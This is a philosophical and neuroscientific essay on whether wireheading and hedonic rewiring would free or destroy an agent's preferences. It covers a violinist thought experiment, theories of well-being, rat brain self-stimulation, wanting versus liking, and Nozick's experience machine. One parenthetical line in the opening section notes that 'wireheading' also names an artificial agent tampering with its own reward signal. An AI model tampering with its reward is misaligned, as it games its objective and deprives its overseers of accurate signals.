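# Whether wireheading and hedonic rewiring would free or destroy an agent's preferences

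## Five ways to change how an agent feels or what it wants

Some writers think people who could redesign the brain mechanisms behind pleasure and desire would be free, for the first time, to choose what they want and enjoy. Others think the redesign would replace people's existing preferences with ones that are easier to satisfy.

Both sides accept that pleasure, craving and motivation depend on mechanisms that evolution built, and that electrodes, drugs and perhaps edited genes can act on those mechanisms directly. They disagree partly because they have different procedures in mind. *Wireheading* means triggering the brain's reward system directly, without its normal triggers, as if someone could feel the reward of a good meal without eating one. (Computer scientists use the same word for an artificial agent that tampers with its own reward signal.) *Hedonic rewiring* means any lasting change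 to how strongly an agent feels pleasure or displeasure, or to what pleases or displeases it.

The word "wirehead" is usually traced to Larry Niven's science fiction. His 1969 story, summarised in SFF Remembrance's *Novella Review* (2025), opens with a man who has starved to death smiling while an implant fed current to his pleasure centres. But a reader who browsed the story's text for the forum thread *Origin of "Wirehead"?* found only "current addiction" there, and found "wirehead" in a Niven story from 1973.

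People now use "wireheading" loosely. One sense in the Alignment Forum's entry on the term covers any method that produces "counterfeit utility" by maximising a good feeling while failing to realise what we value. That definition already implies that wireheading is bad, since nobody wants a counterfeit. David Pearce, who hopes to end suffering through genetic engineering, objects in HedWeb's *Wirehead Hedonism versus paradise engineering* that critics can picture only two outcomes: soma, the drug that keeps the citizens docile in Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, and a laboratory rat that stimulates its own brain until it dies. He proposes a permanently higher level of well-being that still has ups and downs, so an argument against living like the rat may not apply to his proposal.

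### One violinist, five offers

A violinist loves playing for other people and hates practising. She puts up with scales because she cannot play well without them, but she skips them more often than she would like. A clinic offers her five procedures.

1. An electrode in her reward system, with a button that she can press whenever she wants.
2. An experience machine, after the philosopher Robert Nozick's thought experiment. Her body floats in a tank while the machine gives her the experiences of a great violinist's career, and she does not know that she is in it.
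3. A baseline shift, which raises the general level of her mood and aims to keep the order in which she enjoys things.
4. Targeted rewiring, which makes practice enjoyable and leaves the rest of her alone.
5. Desire replacement, after which she no longer cares about the violin and wants only to count blades of grass. The grass counter is John Rawls's invention. As Heathwood (2014), in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, retells the case, a person of great talent has no aim in life except to count the grass in park squares and well-trimmed lawns.

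| Procedure | Her feelings | Her desires | The world her desires are about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electrode | A strong reward at each press, about nothing in particular | The desire to play remains, beside a new and stronger pull towards the button | No better playing, and probably fewer concerts |
| Experience machine | The joys of a great career | Unchanged | No listeners, no hall, no violin |
| Baseline shift | Better across the board; concerts still beat scales | Unchanged, if the procedure works as intended | Much as before |
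| Targeted rewiring | Practice becomes a pleasure | The same end, and now a liking for the means | More practice, and probably better concerts |
| Desire replacement | Contentment while she counts | The old end gone and a new one in its place | Well-counted lawns and no concerts |

Some of these entries are guesses about brains. Pearce writes that stimulation of the pleasure centres never palls, but the Alignment Forum entry mentions some evidence that reward is distinct from pleasure. If so, the current might keep the violinist pressing without giving her much pleasure. The baseline shift is meant to preserve the order of her enjoyments, but it might not, since a musician who feels splendid whatever happens might mind a bad concert less than she used to.

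### Preferences and what they are about

A preference ranks one thing above another. The violinist, for example, prefers a life with concerts to a life without them. A desire is a pull towards a single thing, but wanting one thing more than another amounts to a preference, so philosophers use the two words interchangeably. Either can show in what she feels drawn to, what she judges to be better or what she chooses, and these can disagree. On a cold morning she may not feel like playing her scales, judge that she should, and stay in bed.

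Most desires are first-order, meaning they are about something other than the agent's own desires, such as a full hall, a cup of coffee or an end to the scales. A second-order desire is a desire about one's desires, such as the violinist's wish that she wanted to practise. The fourth procedure would satisfy that wish, while the fifth would remove a first-order desire that she has never wished to lose.

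The violinist's reason for practising also matters. Heathwood describes someone who wants snow in the mountains only for the sake of a skiing trip. If she cancels the trip and it snows anyway, the snow does her no good, even though she got what she wanted. Desire theorists therefore usually count only intrinsic desires, which are desires for things wanted for their own sake. The violinist likewise wants to practise only for the sake of her concerts, and would stop if she could play well without it. Targeted rewiring could make her want to practise for its own sake, and then an hour of scales would count as good for her even if her concert were cancelled.

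The intentional object of a feeling or desire is what it is about. The violinist's joy after a recital is about the recital, and her dread on Monday is about the scales. Pearce argues that feelings have objects because raw highs and lows attached to nothing would have been useless to an animal's genes. On his account, natural selection tied good and bad feeling to the animal's representations of the world, and through them to its behavior. The electrode breaks the link between feeling and representation. The machine keeps that link, but the violinist's joy is then about an audience that does not exist.

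This is possible because a feeling can be about an unreal concert, but an unreal concert cannot fulfil a desire to give one. On the standard account, which Heathwood sets out, a desire is fulfilled if what the person wants happens, whether or not she feels anything when it does. A violinist in the machine therefore feels satisfied although her desire to give a concert is unfulfilled. If she instead dies believing that her recording was lost, when in fact thousands of people love it, she got what she wanted without feeling satisfied.

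### Three theories of what is good for her

Whether the clinic would benefit the violinist depends on what well-being is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* uses the term for what is ultimately good for a person, as opposed to what is useful to her or morally admirable in her. Her listeners lose something if she gives up the violin, but whether she loses anything is a separate question. Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025) adds that every plausible ethical view gives well-being some weight, so what well-being is matters to people who agree on little else. Derek Parfit sorted the answers into three families in 1984, and many philosophers, some of them listed in *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being*, have kept his classification.

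**Hedonism.** The handbook chapter *Hedonism* (2015) broadly defines hedonism as the view that all and only positive experiences are good for a person, and all and only negative ones are bad. Jeremy Bentham measured a pleasure by its intensity and duration. At first sight, a hedonist approves of all five procedures and ranks them by how much pleasure they produce. The electrode may well come first, if the current does produce pleasure and someone feeds the violinist. Life in the machine is as good as any real career that feels the same, and counting grass is as good as giving concerts if she enjoys it as much.

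There is a serious reason for the tie between the machine and the real career, even though it can look absurd. The chapter describes a man whose brother has moved to Australia and lost all contact with him. In a single day the brother enjoys a party, breaks an arm, learns that he is dying and then learns that he is not. It is hard to believe that the man at home has become better and worse off several times that day without noticing. If well-being has to show up in experience, an absent audience cannot harm a violinist who never finds out. According to the chapter, though, this requirement is so close to hedonism that it may persuade only people who are already hedonists.

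Roger Crisp's example of the oyster counts against the electrode. The oyster has a mild, constant pleasure, like floating very drunk in a warm bath, and lives so long that its total pleasure exceeds any human being's. Anyone who would refuse the oyster's life has a reason to hesitate over the electrode, however long the current lasts. Some hedonists accept the oyster's life. Others follow John Stuart Mill and hold that some pleasures are better in kind, or they weigh a pleasure by the worth of its object, which would put a real concert above a simulated one. But if pleasures are weighed by their objects, the violinist might be unable to tell how well her own life is going, and hedonism appealed to many people because it implied that she could. Hedonists can also replace pleasure with happiness. Daniel Haybron remarks that he gets pleasure from a cheeseburger and is no happier for it. If the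 button's pulses are like that pleasure, a hedonist who counts only feelings of happiness could value the button very little and the baseline shift a great deal.

**Desire satisfaction.** Desire theorists hold that a life goes well for a person to the extent that she gets what she wants, and most give stronger desires more weight. At first sight, the machine is bad for the violinist, since she wants listeners and has none. Targeted rewiring is good for her, because more practice leads to better concerts. The baseline shift makes little difference, except that it satisfies any desire she had to feel better.

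The electrode and grass cases are harder for this theory, because each procedure gives the person a new desire and an easy way to fulfil it. Heathwood describes two ways of judging a whole life. One is to add up every fulfilled desire, so thousands of button presses, each strongly wanted, can outweigh a few dozen concerts a year. The other is to ask which whole life the person most wants to lead. Before any surgery, the violinist would choose the life with concerts, but after her desires were replaced she would choose the life on the lawn. The theory in its plain form does not settle which of these answers to use, and much of the dispute about rewiring depends on that choice.

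One long-standing way to deal with foolish desires is to count only informed ones, the desires a person would have if she knew and vividly appreciated the facts. This does not obviously help with Rawls's grass counter. In the version of the case in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wellbeing, welfare, utility and quality of life*, he accepts that his results interest nobody and are of no use, makes no logical mistake, and still wants to count. Heathwood sees no reason why full information must always remove a desire like this. He reports the suspicion that philosophers who expect it to are relying on a judgement that counting grass is not worth doing, which a desire theorist is not entitled to make. The remaining option is to accept that the counter is no worse off for his odd desire, though we may still criticise it on moral or aesthetic grounds.

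**Objective lists.** Objective list theorists hold that certain things, such as friendship, knowledge and achievement, are good for a person whether or not she wants them. At first sight, the electrode and the machine are bad for the violinist because they give her pleasure at most and take away everything else on the list. The lawn is bad for her however content she is. Targeted rewiring is good for her because she achieves more. The baseline shift is also good for her if pleasure is on the list and she goes on with the rest of her life.

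Of the three theories, only this one clearly implies that the lawn is bad for the violinist, but it faces an objection. Peter Railton holds that whatever is intrinsically good for a person must connect with something she would find at least somewhat attractive if she were rational and aware. After the fifth procedure, the violinist feels nothing about a sold-out recital. Heathwood thinks it at least as plausible that friendship or knowledge does not benefit a person who truly has no interest in it as that it does. But the person he imagines is simply strange, whereas the violinist had the interest until a surgeon removed it, and most people will feel that this makes a difference. In their simplest forms, all three theories evaluate a life by what it contains, regardless of how the desires in it came about.

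### Satisfied, surviving, governed

Saying that a procedure "frees" or "destroys" preferences can therefore mean several things. It may concern whether the violinist gets what she prefers, whether she still has the preferences she had beforehand, or whether she governs her preferences, in the sense that her own judgement about what to want guides her desires and actions. The answers to these three questions can differ for the same procedure.

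The machine leaves the violinist's preferences intact but unsatisfied for the rest of her life. Desire replacement turns her into a grass counter who gets what she wants every day, more reliably than any musician does, but who no longer wants anything the violinist wanted. People who accuse both procedures of destroying her preferences are therefore making two different accusations, and answering one does not answer the other.

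We also can't require every preference to survive. Targeted rewiring destroys one too, her aversion to practice. Her second-order desire is evidence that she would be glad to lose that aversion, but she has no desire to lose her love of playing.

Who controls the change is a separate question. Suppose the manager of her orchestra has the fourth procedure done to her while she sleeps. She wakes with the same brain she would have had if she had chosen the operation, and she goes on to give the same concerts. She gets what she wants and her ends are intact, but she had no say in the matter. Philosophers disagree about what makes a desire a person's own, and so about how much this reduces her autonomy. Niven's story also depends on the difference between choosing a change and having it imposed. In its world, as SFF Remembrance explains, people who take up current have only themselves to blame,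 because nobody gets the implant without knowing that addiction will follow. His friend's smiling corpse would look the same whether or not he had chosen the implant, but the detective cannot believe he would have chosen such a death, and it turns out that somebody wanted him dead.

However, choosing a procedure does not guarantee that the violinist will control what she does afterwards. Niven's addicts chose the current and can then do almost nothing else. If her electrode works as theirs does, she could still say she loves playing while she spends the day pressing the button. Each press would fulfil her desire for that press. Depending on how the brain's reward system works, it might also give her much pleasure, or it might only make her want the next one.

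## Wanting, liking and what brain stimulation satisfies

Since the 1950s, psychologists have let rats press a button to stimulate their own brains through an electrode. James Olds noticed the effect of this stimulation while he was giving a rat quarter-second bursts of current as it wandered about an open field. According to the National Academy of Sciences' *James Olds* (1999), the rat kept going back to where it had received the last burst.

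Olds and Milner (1954) then let rats deliver the current themselves, as reported in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area*. NeuWrite West's *Olds & Milner, 1954* describes the method. Each rat spent three hours in a box where pressing a lever sent current to its electrode, followed by half an hour in which the lever did nothing. The experimenters recorded the share of 30-second intervals in which the rat pressed at least once. If it pressed more with the current on than off, they took the current to be rewarding. Rats with electrodes in the septal area, near the middle of the brain, pressed regularly for long periods. At some other sites rats did all they could to avoid the current, and at many others it made no difference.

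The title of Olds and Milner's 1954 paper uses the term "positive reinforcement", which means only that an animal repeats an action that is followed by the current. Norgren (2015), in *James Olds and Pleasure in the Brain*, writes that Olds and Milner "brought pleasure into the brain". But they measured lever presses, which don't establish whether the rats enjoyed the current.

### Pressing rates and the electrified grid

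Olds (1958), in *Self-Stimulation of the Brain*, reviewed the experiments that followed. One used 76 electrodes to sample the midbrain and forebrain. Rats sought out the current at 36 sites and avoided it at 11, while at the other 29 it had no effect on motivation. How often the rats pressed for stimulation varied greatly with the site.

| Electrode site | Presses per hour |
|---|---|
| Near the interpeduncular nucleus, in the midbrain | Up to 7,000 |
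| Back of the hypothalamus | About 5,000 |
| Preoptic area, just in front of the hypothalamus | About 3,000 |
| Front of the hypothalamus | 400 to 1,100 |
| Front of the forebrain | About 200 |

Even the lowest of these rates is well above chance. A rat whose pedal did nothing stepped on it about 25 times in the first hour and about five times an hour or less after that. The first-hour count was higher because the pedal lay in front of the box's only opening.

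Olds wondered whether the pressing was just a compulsion that set in when a rat was shut in a small box. So he had hungry rats run a maze with a pedal at the end. On the first day, their first run took over 100 seconds on average, and on the next three days it took about 50, 30 and 12 seconds. The rats had received no current that day before each of these runs, so they must have remembered the pedal and headed for it.

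Olds measured the strength of the drive for brain stimulation with an electrified grid. A rat could stimulate itself three times at one pedal, and then had to cross the grid to earn three more bursts at another. Olds increased the shock to its feet until it stopped crossing. Well-fed rats running for brain stimulation endured far more painful shocks than rats running for food after 24 hours without eating. He judged the drive in some cases to be at least twice as strong as a day's hunger.

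HedWeb's *Hypermotivation* describes a rat that will not endure shocks to reach food even after ten days without eating, while a wired rat endures them because the current is "so overpoweringly delightful". Olds's 1958 comparison was with only one day's hunger, and he measured how much pain a rat would bear. A strong enough urge could make a rat bear pain without any delight. The shocks may also have hurt the wired rats less, since Olds notes in the abstract of *Self-stimulation of the brain* that rewards tend to reduce sensitivity to pain.

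One of Olds's results fits badly with the idea that the current simply felt good. At many of the sites where rats pressed fastest, the current also seemed to make them hungrier. One rat with a forebrain electrode ate almost 50 percent more under stimulation and pressed over 1,000 times an hour for the current. Psychologists of the time held that a reward works by reducing a drive, but these rats were working to increase one. Olds suggested that the start of a meal, like the start of sex, might be rewarding in itself. Another possibility is that the current produced desire, which kept the rats pressing.

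### Do wired animals press until they die?

Olds's results only partly fit the popular picture of the rat that presses until it dies. Many of his rats had access to the pedal for an hour a day and pressed at a steady rate throughout months of testing. When he gave rats continuous access, those with electrodes in the hypothalamus kept pressing for as long as they physically could. One pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and resumed at the same rate.

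Rats with forebrain electrodes slowed down much sooner. One pressed the pedal 1,000 times in a daily one-hour session, but only 1,000 times in 24 hours when it had the pedal all day. Stimulation therefore palls at some sites, which also counts against Pearce's statement that stimulation of the pleasure centres never palls. These experiments refute the claim that every wired animal presses itself to death, but they lasted two days at most without a break, so they can't rule out that a rat would neglect itself fatally over several weeks.

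Pearce's description on HedWeb of animals that inject themselves with drugs is closer to the popular picture. He writes that rats and monkeys with unlimited heroin keep taking it but still eat and sleep, whereas those with unlimited cocaine do almost nothing else and die within a month. He cites no experiments for this. He also says that people with electrodes do not press themselves to death, and that only depressed or deeply unhappy ones press compulsively. Human drug use varies widely too. In *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, Robinson and Berridge (2024) estimate that 25 to 40 percent of people who try heroin become addicted.

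### What patients said they felt

Rats can't describe what the current feels like. A few patients have, but they were seriously ill, and some depended on the doctor who was asking.

Robert Heath, a psychiatrist at Tulane University, reported on two such patients in the early 1960s. One was a man with narcolepsy, who carried a stimulator that counted how often he chose each of several points in his brain. Over seventeen weeks, the button he pressed most stimulated a point in the septal region. According to *Physical Control of the Mind*, he said this button made him feel "good", as if he were building up to an orgasm, but he could never reach it and often felt impatient and anxious. The button also greatly relieved his narcolepsy. The other patient, who had epilepsy, also enjoyed septal stimulation.

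Heath concluded in *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man* that patients will stimulate themselves at a high rate for reasons other than pleasure. The man with narcolepsy may have been trying to stay awake, to reach the climax that never came, or both.

Heath's reports warrant caution because his patients may well have told him what he hoped to hear. In *The Orgasmic Brain* he claims that stimulating the pleasure systems of violent psychotic patients stopped their rages, and that septal current turned off the pain of cancer. Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008) recounts that in 1972 he tested whether pleasurable stimulation would get a gay man with suicidal depression to have sex with a female prostitute. The impatience and anxiety in the narcoleptic man's report are easier to believe, because Heath hoped to cure people with pleasure and would hardly have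 hoped to hear about them.

*Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy, Jarden and colleagues, 1986) describes the most detailed case, a 48-year-old woman with an electrode in her right thalamus, a region that relays sensory signals. The electrode was for chronic pain, which she had suffered for over a decade, according to io9's *The Curious Case of a Woman Addicted to Her Brain Implant*. Soon after the operation, she found that the current also produced erotic sensations. She kept the current at 75 percent of the maximum, with short bursts at full strength, and felt strongly aroused but had no orgasm.

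When her use was at its worst, the patient stimulated herself all day and neglected her hygiene and her family, according to the passage of the case report that Mind Hacks reproduces. She developed a chronic ulcer on the fingertip she used to turn the dial, and she tampered with the device to get more current. At times she begged to have her access limited, but each time she soon demanded the stimulator back. Her compulsive use went on for at least two years and was later accompanied by anxiety attacks and almost complete inactivity.

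Portenoy and colleagues also found that the current weakened and numbed the left side of her body and impaired her verbal abilities, so anything she said about her feelings while it was on should be interpreted with some care. The ulcer and the neglect do not depend on her words, and they are good evidence of a very strong urge to stimulate herself. It is far less clear how much she enjoyed the later months.

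### How wanting came apart from liking

In the 1980s the leading theory was that dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain's reward system, produces the pleasure of food, sex and drugs. Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson, psychologists at the University of Michigan, accepted this theory. They changed their minds because of experiments that measured pleasure separately from the effort an animal makes to get a reward.

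The researchers measured the animals' facial reactions to taste. Human babies lick their lips at a sweet taste and gape at a bitter one, and apes, monkeys and rats do much the same. An experimenter can put sugar solution directly into a rat's mouth and record its reactions without the rat having to seek or choose anything. The researchers call these reactions "liking", in quotation marks, because they can only infer what the rat feels.

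Experiments on rats suggest that dopamine does not produce pleasure. Drugs that block dopamine receptors did not change the rats' "liking" reactions, such as licking their lips. Berridge and his colleagues then used a toxin to destroy 98 to 99 percent of the dopamine in two reward-related regions of the rats' brains, the nucleus accumbens and the dorsal striatum. These rats never again ate, drank or pursued any reward of their own accord, but they reacted normally to sugar in their mouths.

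The depleted rats could still change how they reacted to tastes, so their lip-licking was not just a fixed reflex. After the researchers taught them to associate the sweet taste with illness, they began to gape at it. When given a drug that makes food more palatable without acting on dopamine, they showed more "liking" for a different sweet taste. They could still react to pleasant and unpleasant tastes, but they had lost the motivation to get up and eat.

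Stimulating the dopamine system had the opposite effect. Rats pursued and ate more food, but their faces showed no more enjoyment of it. Berridge and Robinson call this motivational pull "wanting", or incentive salience, which is narrower than wanting in the ordinary sense. *The neurophysiological Behavioral Perspective Model of consumer choice* explains that an ordinary desire has a goal a person can state, such as giving a concert, while "wanting" is an urge that depends more on cues, such as the sight of a button.

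Human studies support the same conclusion. Robinson and Berridge cite experiments in which suppressing dopamine reduced how much people wanted a drug or other reward without reducing how much they said they liked it. Patients with Parkinson's disease, whose brains have too little dopamine, gave normal ratings to chocolate and vanilla milkshakes even when they were apathetic about getting them.

Pleasure seems to depend on smaller and more fragile structures. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* describes a network of "hedonic hotspots", small areas of tissue that can amplify "liking" reactions to sweetness. *Reconceptualizing anhedonia* locates hotspots in rodents in the shell (outer part) of the nucleus accumbens and in the neighbouring ventral pallidum. Activity there can raise or lower "liking", depending on the exact location. HedWeb reports an account in which the brain's own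 opioids produce pleasure by acting on receptors in the ventral pallidum, and dopamine signals to the same region produce desire.

Pleasure is a difficult target for an electrode because the hotspots that produce it are tiny. Olds estimated that his electrodes fired cells within a radius of at least half a millimetre from the tip. A current aimed at a hotspot would probably reach some of the "wanting" circuitry too, and one that missed might produce a powerful urge but little pleasure.

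Drugs can also produce such an urge. According to Robinson and Berridge, repeated use makes the dopamine systems of vulnerable people overreact to drugs and drug cues, so that they "want" the drug more while liking it no more than before, or even less. Robinson and Berridge call this incentive sensitization. In one experiment they describe, Marian Fischman let cocaine users choose between a button that delivered a very low dose and one that delivered salt water. The users felt nothing from either and insisted that both were placebos, yet they kept pressing the cocaine button more often.

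The rival explanation is that addicts take drugs mainly to escape withdrawal. A similar wish for relief may partly explain why the woman with the thalamic electrode kept pressing, since she had pain before the operation and attacks of anxiety after it. Robinson and Berridge accept that many people take drugs for relief, but point out that people also relapse months or years after withdrawal has ended.

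### New evidence for and against the separation

If wanting and liking are separate, it should be possible to make an animal want something that hurts. Nguyen and Berridge (2025), in *Wanting what hurts*, did this in rats by using laser light to activate neurons in the central amygdala, a region that helps mark things as worth pursuing or avoiding. They placed an electrified rod in the cage and turned on the laser whenever a rat came within two centimetres of it.

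Control rats touched the rod a few times, kicked bedding over it and then kept away, averaging fewer than two shocks a day. Rats in which the laser activated cells with D1 dopamine receptors took more than 14 shocks a day and climbed over a barrier to reach the rod. When the experimenters left the laser off on the fourth day, the average fell to about two. It rose again to more than 11 when they turned the laser back on.

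Nguyen and Berridge also let the rats earn laser light without shocks, to test whether they had endured the shocks just to get the light, as Olds's rats had endured shocks on the grid to get brain current. About 40 percent of the rats did not work for it, although they had gone to the rod almost as often as the others. The light apparently made the rod attractive without being much of a reward by itself. In an earlier experiment, rats that received the light with sugar pursued sugar and ignored cocaine, while rats that received it with cocaine did the reverse.

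This is strong evidence that stimulation can create a want for an arbitrary object, but weaker evidence about pleasure. Only four of the D1 rats failed to work for the light, which is too few to detect a modest difference between them and the rest. The experimenters also assumed that the shocks were still unpleasant, but the rats near the rod did very little defensive burying, so the light may have dulled the pain or made the rod less frightening.

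Other researchers question how often wanting and liking separate outside the laboratory. The review *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* (2025) holds that wanting normally works by influencing how rewarding a thing is. On that view, the exceptions often involve artificial interference with dopamine, or conditions such as addiction. Ratings by healthy people in *Touch Satiety* are consistent with this. When participants had their skin stroked repeatedly, the correlation between how pleasant they found it and how much they wanted it was 0.91, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. So when someone goes back for more, we can usually infer that they enjoyed it. That inference is least safe with an electrode, because an electrode is artificial interference.

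*Frustration brake failure hypothesis of substance use disorders* (2026) calls incentive sensitization a useful but incomplete account of compulsion, because it explains why motivation grows but does little to explain why nothing restrains it. The paper proposes that frustration normally acts as a brake, and that this brake fails in some drug users. This would leave the separation of wanting from liking intact. It might also help explain why the narcoleptic man kept pressing even though he was often impatient and anxious.

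### Whether a press satisfies a preference

Economists often infer what people prefer from what they choose. By that standard, a rat that crosses a painful grid for brain stimulation prefers the stimulation, and it gets what it prefers. The blogger Yvain objects in *Are wireheads happy?* that people can be strongly motivated to do things they don't much enjoy. Someone who had a surgeon wirehead them might end up with no happiness and an overwhelming wish to keep the current running. One commenter replied that "utility" in economic theory just represents an individual's preferences, so it never implied happiness. This is right, but it means that a wirehead's choice to continue the stimulation does not show that the stimulation is good for anyone who cares about how life feels.

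It also matters where the desire came from. Before its first burst of current, one of Olds's rats had no particular interest in the pedal. Afterwards it sniffed in every corner and handled whatever it found until it hit the pedal again, and within a minute or two it was pressing once or twice a second. The current had created the desire that the next press satisfied, so the first press could not have satisfied an existing preference for current.

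All desires have causes, and her first concert may have given the violinist her love of music. But she could describe the reasons music gave her to go on, and she is glad to have them. The woman with the thalamic electrode begged for help in keeping away from it. She wanted the current, but at times she also wanted to be unable to get it. The man with narcolepsy differs because his button relieved an illness that he presumably wanted to be rid of before he ever pressed it. Pressing can therefore satisfy an older preference, but we can't tell whether it does from how often someone presses.

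Some philosophers would say that wanting and liking cannot be separated in the way this discussion assumes. Chris Heathwood holds that being pleased that something is happening is the same as wanting it to happen and believing that it is. If so, any agent that wants the current and knows it is getting it is pleased by definition, including the violinist at her button.

Fischman's cocaine users are not a counterexample to the simple theory, because they didn't believe they were getting cocaine. The rats at the shock rod are harder to explain. They sought contact with the rod, noticed when they had it and often chewed on it, so the theory implies that they enjoyed touching an electrified rod. The dopamine-depleted rats create the opposite problem, since they seemed to enjoy sugar that they would not cross the cage to get.

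Heathwood has a possible reply. According to Smithies's *A Hedonic Theory of Desire*, Heathwood now distinguishes affective desires, which involve feeling, from merely behavioural ones, which move us to act. Only the satisfaction of an affective desire would then count as happiness, and presumably as pleasure. The depleted rats could have an affective desire for the sugar already in their mouths, and the rats at the rod could have a merely behavioural desire to touch it. But on this view, we could not infer that someone enjoys the button from the fact that they press it. We would first have to find out which kind of desire it produces.

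Smithies thinks even affective desires are not enough for pleasure. He imagines a depressed woman, Barbara, who asks a bartender to leave a game on, hoping she will start to enjoy it. She wants to watch, knows she is watching, and feels nothing. The man who kept pressing towards an orgasm he could not reach was in a similar position, although he did feel something. Smithies concludes that pleasure is a distinct attitude that no combination of desire and belief can produce. He then defines desire in terms of pleasure. On his account, to want something is to be disposed to feel pleasure at having it when you imagine that you do, or displeasure at lacking it when you imagine that you don't.

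Smithies borrows Warren Quinn's example of a man who turns on every radio he sees, with no wish to hear anything and no pleasure in the thought of turning them on. Smithies says this man has an urge but no desire, and so no reason to turn on the radios. If the violinist pressed her button in the same way, her presses would satisfy no preference, not even a new one. If she instead felt pleasure at the thought of the next press but nothing when it came, she would have a desire, and fulfilling it would disappoint her every time.

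## The experience machine and what refusing it shows

An electrode would give the violinist a reward that isn't about anything, while the experience machine would also give her everything she can feel about her concerts. In *The Experience Machine*, Nozick (1974) thought that we would still refuse it. Many philosophers have taken this refusal as proof that pleasure is not the only thing that makes a life go well, though it may not prove that. The case also supports a more modest conclusion about what people's preferences are for, which needs much less evidence.

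### Three machines

In Nozick's story, "superduper neuropsychologists" use electrodes to stimulate a person's brain while she floats in a tank, so that she thinks and feels she is writing a great novel or making a friend. She chooses her experiences in advance, and if she runs out of ideas she can browse a library that businesses have compiled from other people's lives. Every two years she leaves the tank for ten minutes or ten hours to choose her experiences for the next two.

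Several stipulations rule out reasons for refusing that have nothing to do with the value of experience. Other people can plug in too, so the person choosing doesn't have to stay outside to look after them. Nozick also sets aside the problem of who will service the machines, and any distress she might feel just before plugging in, since a few bad moments matter little compared with a lifetime of bliss. In his 1989 retelling, the choice covers the rest of her life, and friendly beings from another galaxy provide the machines. He added that the question is whether life in the machine would be the best life, or tie for best, not whether it would be better than a life of torture.

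Nozick gives three reasons for refusing:

1. We want to do certain things, and often we want the experience of doing them only because we want to do them.
2. We want to be a certain sort of person. Someone who has floated in a tank for years is "an indeterminate blob", neither brave nor cowardly, and plugging in is "a kind of suicide".
3. The machine confines us to a world that people have made, and many of us want to stay open to contact with something deeper. Nozick thinks this explains why people argue so fiercely about psychoactive drugs, which some see as small experience machines and others as a way to a deeper reality.

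The second reason is the weakest. A kind woman doesn't stop being kind when she falls asleep, so it isn't obvious that a person in a tank has no character. But a kind woman in the tank will never again do anything kind for anyone, and perhaps that is what bothers people.

Nozick then imagines two more devices. The transformation machine turns us into any sort of person we would like to be, as long as we remain ourselves. A coward could use it to become brave and then climb into the tank. Nozick is sure that nobody would do this, and he infers that something matters besides our experiences and our character. The result machine produces any result in the world that we would have produced ourselves, and adds our contribution to any joint activity. It could fill a hall with delighted listeners while the violinist floats in her tank. People would hear good music, as she wished, but her wish to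 play it to them would remain unfulfilled.

Nozick is most disturbed that these machines live our lives for us. He suggests that we may want to live them ourselves, in contact with reality. But he gives no argument that people would turn down the result machine, and for some wishes they surely wouldn't. A father who wants his daughter to recover from an illness will not much mind if a machine cures her. His preference is as much about the world as the violinist's, but he doesn't need to fulfil it himself.

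### From the refusal to a theory of well-being

Feldman (2011), in *What we learn from the experience machine*, compares Nozick's four paragraphs to a Rorschach test, because different readers find different arguments in them. The best-known argument is aimed at hedonism. Its deductive form, in outline, is the one given in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*:

1. Most reasonable people would refuse the machine, although it offers them more pleasure than real life does.
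2. They would refuse because they care about contact with reality for its own sake.
3. Whatever most reasonable people care about for its own sake is good for them in itself.
4. So contact with reality is good for them in itself.
5. If hedonism is true, nothing except pleasure is good for them in itself.
6. So hedonism is false.

The third premise is the weak one, because what most people value does not settle what is valuable. Silverstein (*In Defense of Happiness*, 2000) thinks readers accept it because "matters" can mean either that we care about something or that it makes our lives go better. He tests the premise by imagining that tobacco companies add a chemical to their cigarettes that soon makes nearly everyone crave them for their own sake. Smoking gives these people no enjoyment and crowds out everything else in their lives, yet they refuse a cure when offered one, because all they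 want is another cigarette. It is hard to believe that smoking is good for them.

The second form of the argument drops that premise and treats the refusal as evidence:

1. Most reasonable people would refuse the machine and care about contact with reality for its own sake.
2. The best explanation is that contact with reality is good for them in itself.
3. So hedonism is probably false.

This version allows that desires sometimes mislead us. But a better explanation of why people refuse would weaken it, and hedonists have proposed several alternatives.

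A third argument uses the same machine and reaches a narrower conclusion:

1. Many of our desires are for something to happen in the world, such as an audience hearing a concert.
2. A desire is fulfilled only if the thing it is about happens.
3. In the machine, these things do not happen.
4. So experience alone cannot fulfil these desires.

A hedonist can accept all four lines, since none of them is about what is good for anyone, and can add that an unfulfilled desire does the violinist no harm as long as she never finds out. Silverstein, who defends hedonism, grants that the thought experiment shows that we care about more than our experiences.

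Nozick supports the first line with an example from 1989. Few of us would wish for our children a very satisfying life in which critics only pretend to admire their work and a seemingly faithful partner has secret affairs. A man in that position enjoys his partner's love because he thinks it is real, and he wants it to be real. Nozick himself, however, holds that contact with reality is important whether or not we want it, and that we want it because it is important. By that standard, someone who longs to spend her life in the tank is making a mistake. The standard desire theory instead implies, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, that the minority who want to plug in would be better off inside.

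### Whether pleasure explains the wish for reality

Silverstein offers hedonists another explanation of the refusal, drawing on the philosophers Richard Brandt and Peter Railton's account of how people come to want things. When something makes a person happy, she begins to want it, and in time she wants it for its own sake. A student may take up philosophy because he enjoys it and later keep at it through long stretches when he doesn't. Silverstein combines this with what Henry Sidgwick called the paradox of hedonism, which is that people who aim only at their own happiness tend to miss it. We therefore learn to care about friends and projects more than about happiness, and to care about the truth because deception nearly always ends in suffering.

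On this account, we have learned to want contact with reality, and that desire serves us well everywhere except in Nozick's story, where losing contact with reality doesn't make us less happy. We would therefore refuse the machine even if hedonism were true, so our refusal is weak evidence against hedonism. Silverstein goes further. He thinks that if every desire can be traced back to happiness, the best explanation is that happiness is the only thing good for us in itself.

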